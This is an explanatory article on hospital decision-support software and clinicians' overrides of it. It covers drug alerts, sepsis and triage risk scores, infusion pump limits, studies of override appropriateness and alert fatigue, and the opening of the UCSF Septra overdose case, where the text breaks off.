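# Clinician Override of Decision-Support Software and the Design of Faster Hospital Decisions

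## Hospital decision-support software and the decisions it enters

Decision-support software uses a patient's data to give clinicians warnings, risk scores or recommendations when they make a decision. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the hospital's software for patient data, orders and notes, and some runs in machines such as drug cabinets and infusion pumps. An alert is the message the software sends when a rule is triggered or a risk score passes a set limit. An override is a clinician's decision to act against the software's advice or bypass one of its locks. Because warnings and locks slow correct decisions as well as catching errors, making them easy to override saves time but lets some errors through.

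By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals had electronic records with some form of decision support, according to PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer on a federal patient-safety website. A 2009 law had given hospitals money to install these systems. Software that estimates risk statistically is now common too. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals had predictive models in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Only about half of the hospitals answered the survey, so the figure is an estimate. Around nine in ten hospitals with these models used them to predict inpatients' risks, and fewer than half used them to recommend treatments.

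### The main kinds of software

Drug alerts are the most familiar kind of decision support. When a physician enters an order, the software checks it against a list of if-then rules. One rule might show a warning if the order is for a penicillin and the patient has a recorded penicillin allergy. Other rules look for excessive doses, duplicate drugs and pairs of drugs that interact badly. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, cite an estimate that up to 65% of inpatients encounter at least one potentially harmful drug combination, which suggests how often such rules can fire. Rules can also catch omissions, such as a missing order for clot prevention after a joint replacement.

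A risk score, by contrast, uses a rule that an algorithm derives from the records of past patients. The best-studied example is the sepsis model of Epic Systems, a large US vendor of health records. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and early treatment matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's second version, which gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Each health system chooses the score that triggers an alert. A higher score means more risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. An alert based on such an estimate is a predictive alert.

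Emergency departments use similar models for triage, the sorting of new arrivals by urgency from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and known illnesses to predict three outcomes: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. If the probability of either of the first two passes a threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. It sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5 by their probability of admission. The recommendation reaches the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation. The nurse can override it simply by entering a different level, but the override matters to the patient because the level largely determines who sees a physician at once, who goes to a fast track and who waits.

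The last kind is a physical lock, as on an automated dispensing cabinet, a computer-controlled drug cupboard on the ward. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) reports that in US hospitals, cabinets linked to the electronic health record generally release only drugs that a prescriber has ordered and a pharmacist has verified. The exceptions are urgent drugs, such as antidotes and those used to insert a breathing tube, which a nurse can remove by override.

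A smart infusion pump has a drug library, a list of minimum and maximum doses and rates. A nurse can confirm and override a soft limit but cannot override a hard one. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) reports that pumps in five intensive care units in Bogotá capped the sedative midazolam at 15 mg an hour and blocked an attempt to program 200. But about a third of the 35,738 infusions ran in a basic mode that bypasses the library. Limits also cannot catch a plausible dose of the wrong drug. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*, a study protocol, cites a hospital-wide count by Husch and colleagues, who found 37 rate errors and 14 wrong drugs and judged that smart pumps without a link to the hospital's other systems would have prevented one of these errors.

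### The parts of an alert

Wright, Goldberg and colleagues reviewed 181 types of rule at a large care network and split each into a trigger, the data it needs, what the software does, and the choices it offers. The most common triggers were a new order and a stored laboratory result. A slightly finer division is useful for following an alert through a hospital. The two alerts in the table are invented, and both appear again below.

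| Part | Dose alert | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the event that starts the check | A physician enters an order | The software computes a new score |
| Threshold: the limit for sending a message | Dose above the ceiling for the patient's kidney function | Score of 25 or more |
| Recipient | The physician | The ward nurse |
| Timing | Before the order goes through | Within minutes of the new score |
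| Message | The dose, the ceiling and the last kidney result | The score and the readings behind it |
| Permitted responses | Cancel, change the dose, or continue with a reason | Call a physician, keep watching, or silence for eight hours |

Each row is a design choice, and a poor choice in one can undermine the others. Triggers fail when the data they need are recorded somewhere they don't check. Sutton and colleagues describe a vaccination reminder for patients without a spleen, who are prone to certain infections. The reminder relied on the problem list in the patient's record, but 71% of the patients whose records mentioned spleen removal did not have it on that list.

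The form of the message can also depend on which data the patient's record contains. *Beyond the threshold*, a paper on using evidence in practice, gives the example of a gonorrhoea rule for men in a certain age range. The rule produces a passive reminder if the record lacks the patient's sexual history and an active alert if all the data are there.

How much control the clinician keeps depends on which responses the software allows. An interruptive alert blocks the screen until the clinician responds. A soft stop lets the clinician override the alert alone, while a hard stop forbids the action or requires a third party's approval.

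### The path of a drug order

Suppose a ward physician orders 2,000 mg of vancomycin, an intravenous antibiotic, for an 80-kilogram man with a serious skin infection and weak kidneys. The kidneys clear vancomycin, so the dose alert from the table appears. She overrides it, typing "loading dose" as the reason. She is right, because the size of a first dose depends on body weight, and kidney function matters only for the doses that follow. The alert's rule doesn't distinguish first doses from later ones. Her override takes 15 seconds and raises the hospital's override rate, the share of displayed alerts that clinicians override, although nothing has gone wrong.

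The order waits for a pharmacist, who opens it at 14:20, reads the reason and approves it. He could have phoned the physician or declined to verify the order, which would have held it up far more firmly than the alert did. The pharmacy prepares the bag and delivers it at 14:50. The nurse, who has been busy with another patient, reaches the bedside at 15:05 and scans the barcodes on the bag and the man's wristband so the software can compare both with the order. The man can still refuse the drug or mention a reaction that nobody recorded.

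She means to run the infusion over 120 minutes but enters 12. The resulting rate is above the pump's hard limit, so the pump does not start. She corrects the figure and the infusion begins at 15:10.

On the same order, the software was wrong at the dose alert, which the physician needed a way to override, and right at the pump, where the patient was better off because the nurse could not override it. The alert took 15 seconds of the 70 minutes. The order spent 20 minutes in the pharmacist's queue, preparation and delivery took 30, and the last stretch to the bedside took another 20. These times are invented, but complaints about such waits are real. In *Nurses’ perceptions of and satisfaction with the use of automated dispensing cabinets*, a survey at heart and cancer centres in Qatar, 37 written comments described slow filling of prescriptions, especially urgent ones, where hospital policy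 allowed 30 minutes from order to dose. Another 49 nurses disliked queuing for drugs, though close to two-thirds of respondents rarely had to. *Qualitative analysis to explore the barriers and facilitators* reports that nurses at an English hospital trust also queued when cabinets first arrived, until software let them request drugs from elsewhere on the ward.

Health systems can choose whether pharmacists check a drug order before or after the patient gets the drug. Inspectors expect US pharmacists to check nearly every order before the drug goes out, with exceptions for emergencies. In Finland, as Shermock and colleagues describe it, pharmacists mostly check a limited set of orders afterwards, on weekdays, and nurses can give a drug before anyone has verified the order. This removes the 20-minute queue but leaves the nurse as the main defence against a bad order. Physicians and nurses at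 Helsinki University Hospital asked for pharmacist checks at weekends too, after reviews of severe ordering errors.

### The path of a risk score

A predictive alert is triggered by data, without a request from anyone. Suppose a woman of 68 is recovering from bowel surgery. At 01:30 an assistant measures a fast pulse and a fever, which he enters in her record at 02:05. At 02:15 the software recalculates her score, which rises from 18 to 31. The hospital's threshold is 25, so the software sends a message to the nurse's phone. The nurse reads it at 02:25 and reaches the bedside ten minutes later. The patient looks ill, so the nurse calls a physician, who orders blood cultures and antibiotics at 03:00. The order then goes through the steps just described.

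Half of those 90 minutes passed before there was any alert, and most of that delay occurred because the readings had not yet reached the record. Some of the remaining time was spent waiting for a physician. A standing order, which gives nurses advance permission to start specified tests or treatments, would have let the nurse draw the blood cultures at 02:35.

Either the nurse or the physician could have overruled the score. The nurse might have attributed the pulse to pain and silenced the alert, and the physician might have examined the patient and withheld antibiotics. Nothing would have blocked either of them, because clinicians can override a message of this kind by doing nothing.

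Silencing a model after an alert can make its predictions less accurate. Tuttle and colleagues simulated this on records from three Massachusetts hospitals, muting the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert. They measured how well the scores separated patients who would soon develop sepsis from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Muting lowered the result from 0.62 to 0.53. They think this probably happened because an early false alert suppresses later ones, which come closer to the illness.

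### How often an alert is right

Three measures describe the accuracy of an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is the accuracy that a nurse receiving them experiences.

Suppose 1,000 patients are on the wards and 2% of them, 20 people, have the condition. With a sensitivity of 80%, the software flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. The other 980 are free of it, and a specificity of 90% means that a tenth of them, 98 people, set off an alert anyway. That makes 114 alerts, of which 16 are right: 16 ÷ 114, or about 14%. In general, with *p* for the share of patients who have the condition,

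positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

The low figure comes mostly from *p*. If 10% of the patients had the condition, the same software would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of the alerts would be correct.

Real results are close to the example. Tuttle and colleagues ran Epic's model silently over 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 25, they found a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. However, sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, but a smaller share of the older group's alerts was correct (13.7% against 22.9%) because specificity was only 67.8% in the older group, compared with 99.2%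 in the younger.

The result also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual scores. Those figures count each stay once. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, only about 4% of positive scores were correct, or about 24 false positives for each true one.

A hospital cannot easily change how common a condition is, but it can move the threshold. Here are the same 1,000 patients at three settings, again with invented accuracy figures:

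| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 95% | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |
| Middle | 80% | 90% | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Low | 90% | 80% | 18 | 2 | 196 | 8% |

Lowering the alert threshold from high to middle finds four more patients but adds 49 false alerts, about 12 for each patient found. Lowering it from middle to low finds two more and adds 98 false alerts, or 49 for each. If a bedside check takes ten minutes, checking those 98 false alerts takes about 16 hours of nursing time. Whether finding the last two patients justifies that time depends on how much harm a missed case does and what the nurses would otherwise have been doing.

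A hospital also can't simply adopt another hospital's alert threshold. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, each with a locally tuned version of Epic's model. The University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters across the four systems were sepsis. Michigan would have had fewer false alerts with Emory's threshold, but it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases.

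## What counts as an override and when it is the right choice

About six of every seven sepsis alerts in the Massachusetts study were false, so clinicians would have been right to override most of them. Drug alerts can be even less accurate. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of safety unless someone determines which were justified, and overrides are also harder to count than they seem.

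### Decisions and clicks

An override occurs when a clinician notices the software's advice and chooses to do something else. The software can't record the noticing or the choice. Its log shows only that an alert appeared and the order went through anyway, and several kinds of behaviour produce that same entry.

The physician who ordered vancomycin read the dose alert and had a reason to continue, so she overrode it. If she had closed the alert without reading it, the log would look the same, but she would not have made a decision about the dose. She also would not have made one if the alert had been a line of text she never saw. Leaving the order unsigned while she asked the pharmacist would have postponed her response, and signing it but cutting the dose an hour later would have been late compliance. A hospital may record either of these last two cases as an override, depending on how it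 counts them.

A workaround avoids triggering the alert. A physician might split a large dose into two orders that each stay under the limit. The log would then contain no alert and no override, although she has gone against the rule.

Failing to notice an alert can hurt patients. Adrian Wong, a pharmacist who led a study of overrides in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, described two cases to HealthLeaders, a trade news outlet. Both patients had a recorded reaction to a drug, received it again although alternatives existed, and had a similar reaction. The physicians "might not even have realized that they had encountered this alert at all", he said, because they see so many alerts.

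Logs can also miss overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied drug alerts that require no response in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. They reviewed the patients' records for 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as accepted. Many physicians had dropped an order after the alert and later placed the identical order again. The researchers counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override, which brought the total to 355 of 382 alerts (92.9%) and meant that at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides. The same group had earlier found a rate of 61.9% from logs alone, but the two figures aren't fully comparable because the hospital had since changed the supplier of its drug rules and the new sample came from 20 alerts that physicians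 often override.

### Four possible results

An alert can be right or wrong for the patient, and the clinician can follow it or override it. The table shows how many cases Park and colleagues placed in each cell.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Alert is right for this patient | The alert helps to prevent an error (13) | A useful warning is lost (15) |
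| Alert is wrong for this patient | The software leads the clinician into an error (8) | The clinician corrects the software (340) |

The researchers could not classify the physician's response in another six cases. In eight cases, the alert was wrong and the physician responded poorly, and the researchers did not count these as overrides. Following wrong advice is one form of automation bias.

The exact numbers are uncertain because agreement between the reviewers was limited. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.47 on whether an alert was right and only 0.28 on whether the physician's response was. Part of the difficulty is defining "right". Two drugs may interact as an alert says, but the advice to avoid the pair can still be wrong for a dying patient who needs both for comfort. Reviewers also have to judge a decision by what the clinician could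 have known at the time, since a patient can come to harm after a sensible decision or avoid harm after a careless one.

An override is usually the right choice when the clinician knows something that the rule leaves out. In the Boston study, physicians overrode 99 allergy alerts for acetaminophen (paracetamol), but only 10 of those patients had a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The others had reacted to a combination product, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone. Other alerts in the study warned of two blood thinners when the physician was replacing one with the other, because the software still treated the old drug as active. Of 170 kidney alerts in patients with sudden kidney injury, 88 were for patients whose kidneys were already recovering.

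### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies from hospitals and outpatient clinics. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, meaning clinically justified under criteria set in advance. Both percentages depended heavily on the type of alert.

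| Alert type | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

These ranges come from the individual study results that Poly and colleagues list. Their summary differs in places, giving the low end of the range for appropriate overrides as 63.4% for allergy alerts and 27% for kidney alerts.

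The overall minimum of 46.2% is doubtful too. Poly and colleagues' review lists it for *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017), a three-year study at a 793-bed hospital. But Wong told HealthLeaders that clinicians in what appears to be the same study overrode almost three-quarters of alerts, and that 40% of those overrides were inappropriate. The review's separate rates for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts in this study are also all above 46.2%.

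The reasons clinicians gave most often were "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated before". For dose alerts, they also wrote that the benefit outweighed the risk, and for duplicate-drug alerts, that they were switching the patient from one drug to the other. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) note in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* that pharmacists who review the orders often find the reasons ambiguous. A pharmacist who reads "will monitor" doesn't learn which test the physician plans, when it will happen, or who will look at the result.

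### How reviewers judge an override

Reviewers usually draw up criteria for each type of alert from guidelines and from the experience of physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Two people then check the overrides against the patients' records and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third reviewer. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, agreement was high, between 0.79 and 0.97 on the scale described above. This shows that the reviewers applied their criteria consistently, though another team might have chosen different criteria.

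*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 496 overridden drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. The review first sorted the overrides by drug pair. Overriding an alert for sildenafil with nitroglycerin, for example, counted as inappropriate because the combination can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, while overriding an alert for a drug applied to the skin or eyes counted as appropriate. By this test, 338 overrides, or 68.2%, were appropriate.

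The researchers then checked whether prescribers had done what they said they would. A prescriber who promised to monitor digoxin, a heart drug, had to have ordered a blood test within two weeks. For methotrexate, which can damage bone marrow, the limit was three days. Prescribers gave the reason "will monitor as recommended" for 121 otherwise appropriate overrides, but did the monitoring for only 43 (35.5%). Across all 338 otherwise appropriate overrides, they carried out the intended action in 214. Counting an override as appropriate only if the prescriber followed through lowers the rate from 68% to 43%.

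On the other hand, prescribers picked "other" and wrote nothing in 80 cases, and the notes contained a possible reason for 70 of them. The stated reason is therefore a poor guide, since it can make an override look either more or less justified than the notes do.

The choice of cases matters as much as the criteria. Slight and colleagues took their sample from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. The lowest figure in Poly and colleagues' range, 29.4%, comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which reviewed 300 warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys. Two hundred of these warnings had gone to frequent overriders, and the reviewers knew they might be judging such prescribers. The 0% for interaction alerts comes from a study of overrides for which the clinician had given "inaccurate warning" as the reason.

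Software quality can also affect these figures. In 2015 Brigham and Women's replaced a record system that it had built and tuned itself with a commercial one. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared the two systems and found that the number of alerts rose about fivefold after the change. In the old system, intensive-care clinicians overrode 74% of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged only 27% of those overrides appropriate, according to *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017). In the new system, clinicians overrode 97%, and reviewers judged 87.5% of the overrides they examined appropriate.

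Overriding kidney alerts was more often correct because the alerts had become worse, probably not because physicians' judgment had improved threefold. About half of the new kidney overrides concerned potassium, magnesium and similar orders, for which the old system had no active alerts, and most of these warnings were clinically trivial.

### What happened after overrides in six intensive care units

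Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether patients suffered adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine) after overrides. Wong's Boston study ran from July 2016 to April 2017 and covered dose, allergy, interaction, kidney and older-patient alerts. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of the 24,231 alerts the software showed.

The team reviewed 2,448 overrides from 712 hospital stays, drawn from alert groups that a pilot study had picked out for frequency and possible harm. Two clinical pharmacists judged 81.6% of these overrides appropriate, but that figure may not hold for all of the roughly 21,400 overrides.

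The alerts for older patients differed from the rest. Clinicians overrode only 2.3% of them, and just 3 of the 21 overrides that the pharmacists reviewed were appropriate.

Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides. Other reviewers, who didn't know how the pharmacists had judged the overrides, found 56 adverse drug events, 4 definite and 52 possible. The published rates were 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were 6.14 times as high when the override was inappropriate.

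The two rates do not fit the total of 56 events. If 18.4% of the 1,636 overrides were inappropriate, the same share as in the whole sample, the rates would imply about 50 events after inappropriate overrides and 37 after appropriate ones, or about 86 in all. The rates by alert type, which Poly and colleagues reproduce, may explain the discrepancy.

| Alert type | Overrides reviewed | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
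|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 1,806 | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Kidney function | 303 | 30.8 | 0 |
| Allergy | 277 | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Dose | 41 | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Older patients | 21 | 11.1 | 0 |

The unweighted averages of the last two columns are 16.5 and 2.74, so the headline rates seem to give 21 older-patient overrides the same weight as 1,806 interaction overrides. They therefore can't be used to divide the 56 events between appropriate and inappropriate overrides. Working back from the separate rates gives a rough estimate of 34 events after inappropriate overrides and 22 after appropriate ones, assuming that interacting drugs reached patients about equally often in both groups. If this is near the truth, fewer than a fifth of the overrides preceded more than half of the possible harm.

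That is a good reason to examine inappropriate overrides closely, but it doesn't show that following the alert would have prevented the injuries, because the study compared some overrides with others. It had no group of similar patients whose physicians followed the alert.

There is also a problem with the most common harm, a long QT interval, which accounted for 36 of the 56 cases. This is a delay in the heart's electrical recovery that can lead to a dangerous rhythm, and the researchers counted any corrected reading above 500 milliseconds. The pharmacists considered the patient's QT interval before treatment, among other facts, when they judged overrides. A patient who started with a long interval was therefore more likely to have an override judged inappropriate and more likely to pass 500 milliseconds afterwards, whatever the drug did. The statistical adjustment did not include the starting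 interval.

In the single life-threatening event, the patient arrived with an interval of 535 milliseconds, already over the limit. A clinician overrode an alert about combining trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, with ritonavir, an antiviral the patient took at home. The patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation, and quetiapine can lengthen the interval by itself. The patient went into cardiac arrest and died a few days later. Cancelling the trazodone might have helped, but the long interval and the quetiapine would have remained.

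Following an alert also has risks, because the patient then goes untreated or gets another drug. If clinicians had followed all 2,448 alerts, they would have stopped or changed about 2,000 orders that the pharmacists considered justified.

Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern, with lower rates, when they reviewed 1,418 overrides of high-dose alerts. They judged 88.8% appropriate and counted 5.0 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. In the earlier study, only 44% of dose overrides were appropriate, but that figure is based on 41 cases, most involving sedatives of one class.

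### Does a high override rate mean that clinicians ignore safety?

In nearly all the studies, clinicians overrode most alerts, even allowing for sloppy counting. Critics often infer from this that clinicians are ignoring safety.

The argument wrongly assumes that an override always means the clinician disregarded the risk. The missing blood tests in primary care show that this sometimes happens, but 43 of those 121 prescribing decisions led to the recommended monitoring. In those cases, the alert may have done some good even though the log shows an override.

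The argument also depends on most of the overridden alerts being right. In the Boston sample, about four-fifths of the overrides were justified, and in Seoul nearly all were. So the complaint doesn't hold in general. It could still be true of particular hospitals, but we can't identify them from their override rates.

Two hypothetical hospitals use the same software. Each gets 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are right and 900 are wrong. At hospital A, physicians read the alerts and nearly always tell the right ones from the wrong ones. At hospital B, physicians follow one alert in ten at random.

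| | Right alerts followed | Right alerts overridden | Wrong alerts followed | Wrong alerts overridden | Override rate | Overrides that are appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 95 | 5 | 5 | 895 | 90% | 99% |
| Hospital B | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 90% |

Both hospitals have a 90% override rate. Hospital A catches 95 of the 100 real problems, while hospital B catches only 10 and makes 90 needless changes. A reviewer who sampled only hospital B's overrides would still find 90% of them appropriate, which is better than the Boston figure, because even careless overrides are usually justified when most alerts are wrong.

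A hospital therefore also needs to know what share of correct alerts its clinicians follow, which it can't learn from reviewing overrides alone. In the Seoul data, about 96% of overrides were appropriate (340 of 355), but physicians followed only 13 of the 28 correct alerts.

### Overrides as training data

Some developers want to use overrides to improve the software. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by employees of the company Altitude, proposes treating each override as a statement of preference. The idea comes from chatbot training, in which people compare two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A clinician who chooses a different treatment from the one the software recommends has made a similar comparison, and the patient's later health may show whether the choice was good.

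A simple vote among clinicians would go wrong because some responses give little information about the treatment. In the paper's example, guidelines recommend a heart-failure drug. An experienced internist checks the patient's results and accepts the advice, and hers is the only response that gives much information about the drug. A nurse practitioner who has never started the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist, and a third clinician accepts the advice because she accepts 95% of all advice.

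So the proposal weights each choice by the clinician's estimated skill in that field, from 0 to 1. In simplified form, if the software recommends *r* and the clinician might choose *a*,

probability of preferring *a* = σ(β × [value of *a* − value of *r*]), with β = β₀ + β₁ × skill.

The value is the software's estimate of how good an action is for this patient in this organisation. The function σ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when the values are equal. A higher β means the clinician's choice follows the values more closely, so the software learns more from it.

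Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override the heart-failure advice because they lack experience, and 15 skilled ones accept it. A plain count would teach the software to drop good advice. If the inexperienced clinicians have a weight of 0.3 each and the skilled ones a weight of 1, the count becomes 10.5 against 15 and the advice survives. (These weights are invented.)

Singh and colleagues also sort overrides by cause. If the clinician knew something that the record lacked, the software needs more data. If a local protocol required something else, the software needs that protocol added. If the clinician lacked skill, they need support, and if they lacked time, the software should discard the case. Only a real disagreement on the same facts should directly change the recommendation.

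Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the software has to infer the labels. A tired physician who closes a box unread looks much like one who disagrees with its advice. Singh and colleagues admit that habitual acceptance would bias the software towards its existing advice in the early months, before there are outcomes to check it against. Outcomes are often missing because patients go elsewhere for care or decline in ways nobody records. Even a recorded hospital admission after a referral may be unrelated to the referral.

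The method can also misjudge clinicians' skill. It rates them as more skilled when the software's current model predicts their choices well, so a physician who keeps rejecting bad advice for good reasons would at first look incompetent. Singh and colleagues propose to catch such errors by checking the trained model against patient outcomes. But once the software stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so a mistake may never be discovered. The estimated value of an action also includes its economic value under the organisation's payment contract, which a patient might not want counted.

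They designed the scheme for long-term illness, where the same clinicians see the same patients for months, and they have not yet published any test of its predictions. They say hospital alerts provide much less information, because each one captures a single choice with little context and no follow-up. The Boston records support this. Physicians gave a reason for only 28% of the interaction overrides that the team reviewed, and two-thirds of those reasons were "will monitor".

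## Alert fatigue and the upkeep of alerts

In the Seoul study, physicians followed fewer than half of the correct drug alerts. The usual explanation for such lapses is alert fatigue, which means that clinicians get so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they pay less attention to all of them, including the important ones. This explanation is plausible, but researchers have rarely tested it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to clinicians. Only one review gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

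### Measuring fatigue

Ray and colleagues propose tracking the share of appropriate responses to alerts, meaning correct alerts that clinicians follow and wrong ones that they override. Neither the number of alerts nor the override rate measures attention, since clinicians should override wrong alerts. They would define fatigue as a lasting, statistically significant fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes such as seasonal workload. They describe this as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

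An invented hospital shows how the measure would behave. Each month it gets 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are correct.

| | Correct alerts followed | Wrong alerts overridden | Appropriate responses | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 140 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 90% | 82% |
| One year later | 60 of 200 | 780 of 800 | 84% | 92% |
| If clinicians override everything | 0 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 80% | 100% |

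Over the year, the share of correct alerts that clinicians follow falls from 70% to 30%, but the proposed measure falls by only six points. It can't fall below 80% unless clinicians also start following wrong alerts. A hospital whose alerts are mostly wrong would do better to calculate the measure for correct alerts alone. It would also need a baseline from before the fatigue set in and reviewers who agree on what was appropriate; the Seoul reviewers often disagreed.

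Ray and colleagues also argue that when override rates differ by alert type, the cause may be something other than fatigue. In one outpatient study they discuss, drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. If clinicians were tired of alerts in general, they would override every type about equally often. Uneven rates suggest that clinicians were choosing which alerts to override, and perhaps underestimating interactions because the alerts didn't show the danger clearly. In that case the hospital should make the severity clearer, because cutting back interaction alerts could remove some that patients need.

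In the Boston intensive care units, clinicians overrode most alerts but very few of those about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they must have read at least some alerts. These uneven rates don't rule out fatigue, because a physician who has seen hundreds of trivial interaction alerts may stop reading that type and still read the others.

### Overload and repetition

Frequent alerts could reduce clinicians' attention in two ways. One is overload, where clinicians have too much to read and too little time to sort useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitisation, where they respond less to an alert each time they see it, even if they see few others. The remedy for overload is to show fewer uninformative alerts, while desensitisation requires retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

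Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at community health centres in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders for care such as vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

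To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians with each other. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower rate of accepting reminders. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% when there are four and about 10% when there are five. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, defined as the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate could not have fallen much further.

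To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six newly launched reminders month by month. Only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak and then a decline. Many patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

These results favour overload, but less strongly than they first appear to. A reminder usually disappears once the clinician acts on it, so clinicians who ignore reminders will see more of them and more repeats. Low acceptance may therefore have caused some of the extra reminders. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what we would expect from overload. The desensitisation test covered only six reminders, shown to people who typically received more than 4,000 a year and might have stopped paying attention long before.

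Ancker and colleagues cite other studies that support both explanations, desensitisation and overload. Embi and Leonard found that physicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitisation. Baseman and colleagues ran a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. Recipients' odds of remembering the content fell by 41% with each extra message per week. The trial is better evidence for overload than a comparison of clinicians, although an email is very different from an alert that interrupts an order.

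### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013, a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave 16-year-old Pablo Garcia about 39 times the intended dose of Septra, an antibiotic. Garcia had a rare genetic disease and was in hospital for a colonoscopy. He was due to take one tablet of the drug that evening. Robert Wachter, who headed hospital medicine at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

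The error began with a correction. Salber, in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, explains that a pharmacist asked the resident physician to change her order so that the dose would be 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. She typed 160. But her first order had used milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the order form kept that unit. The order became 160 mg for each kilogram, or 38½ tablets. (This implies a weight of about 38.5 kg and a dose of 6,160 mg.)

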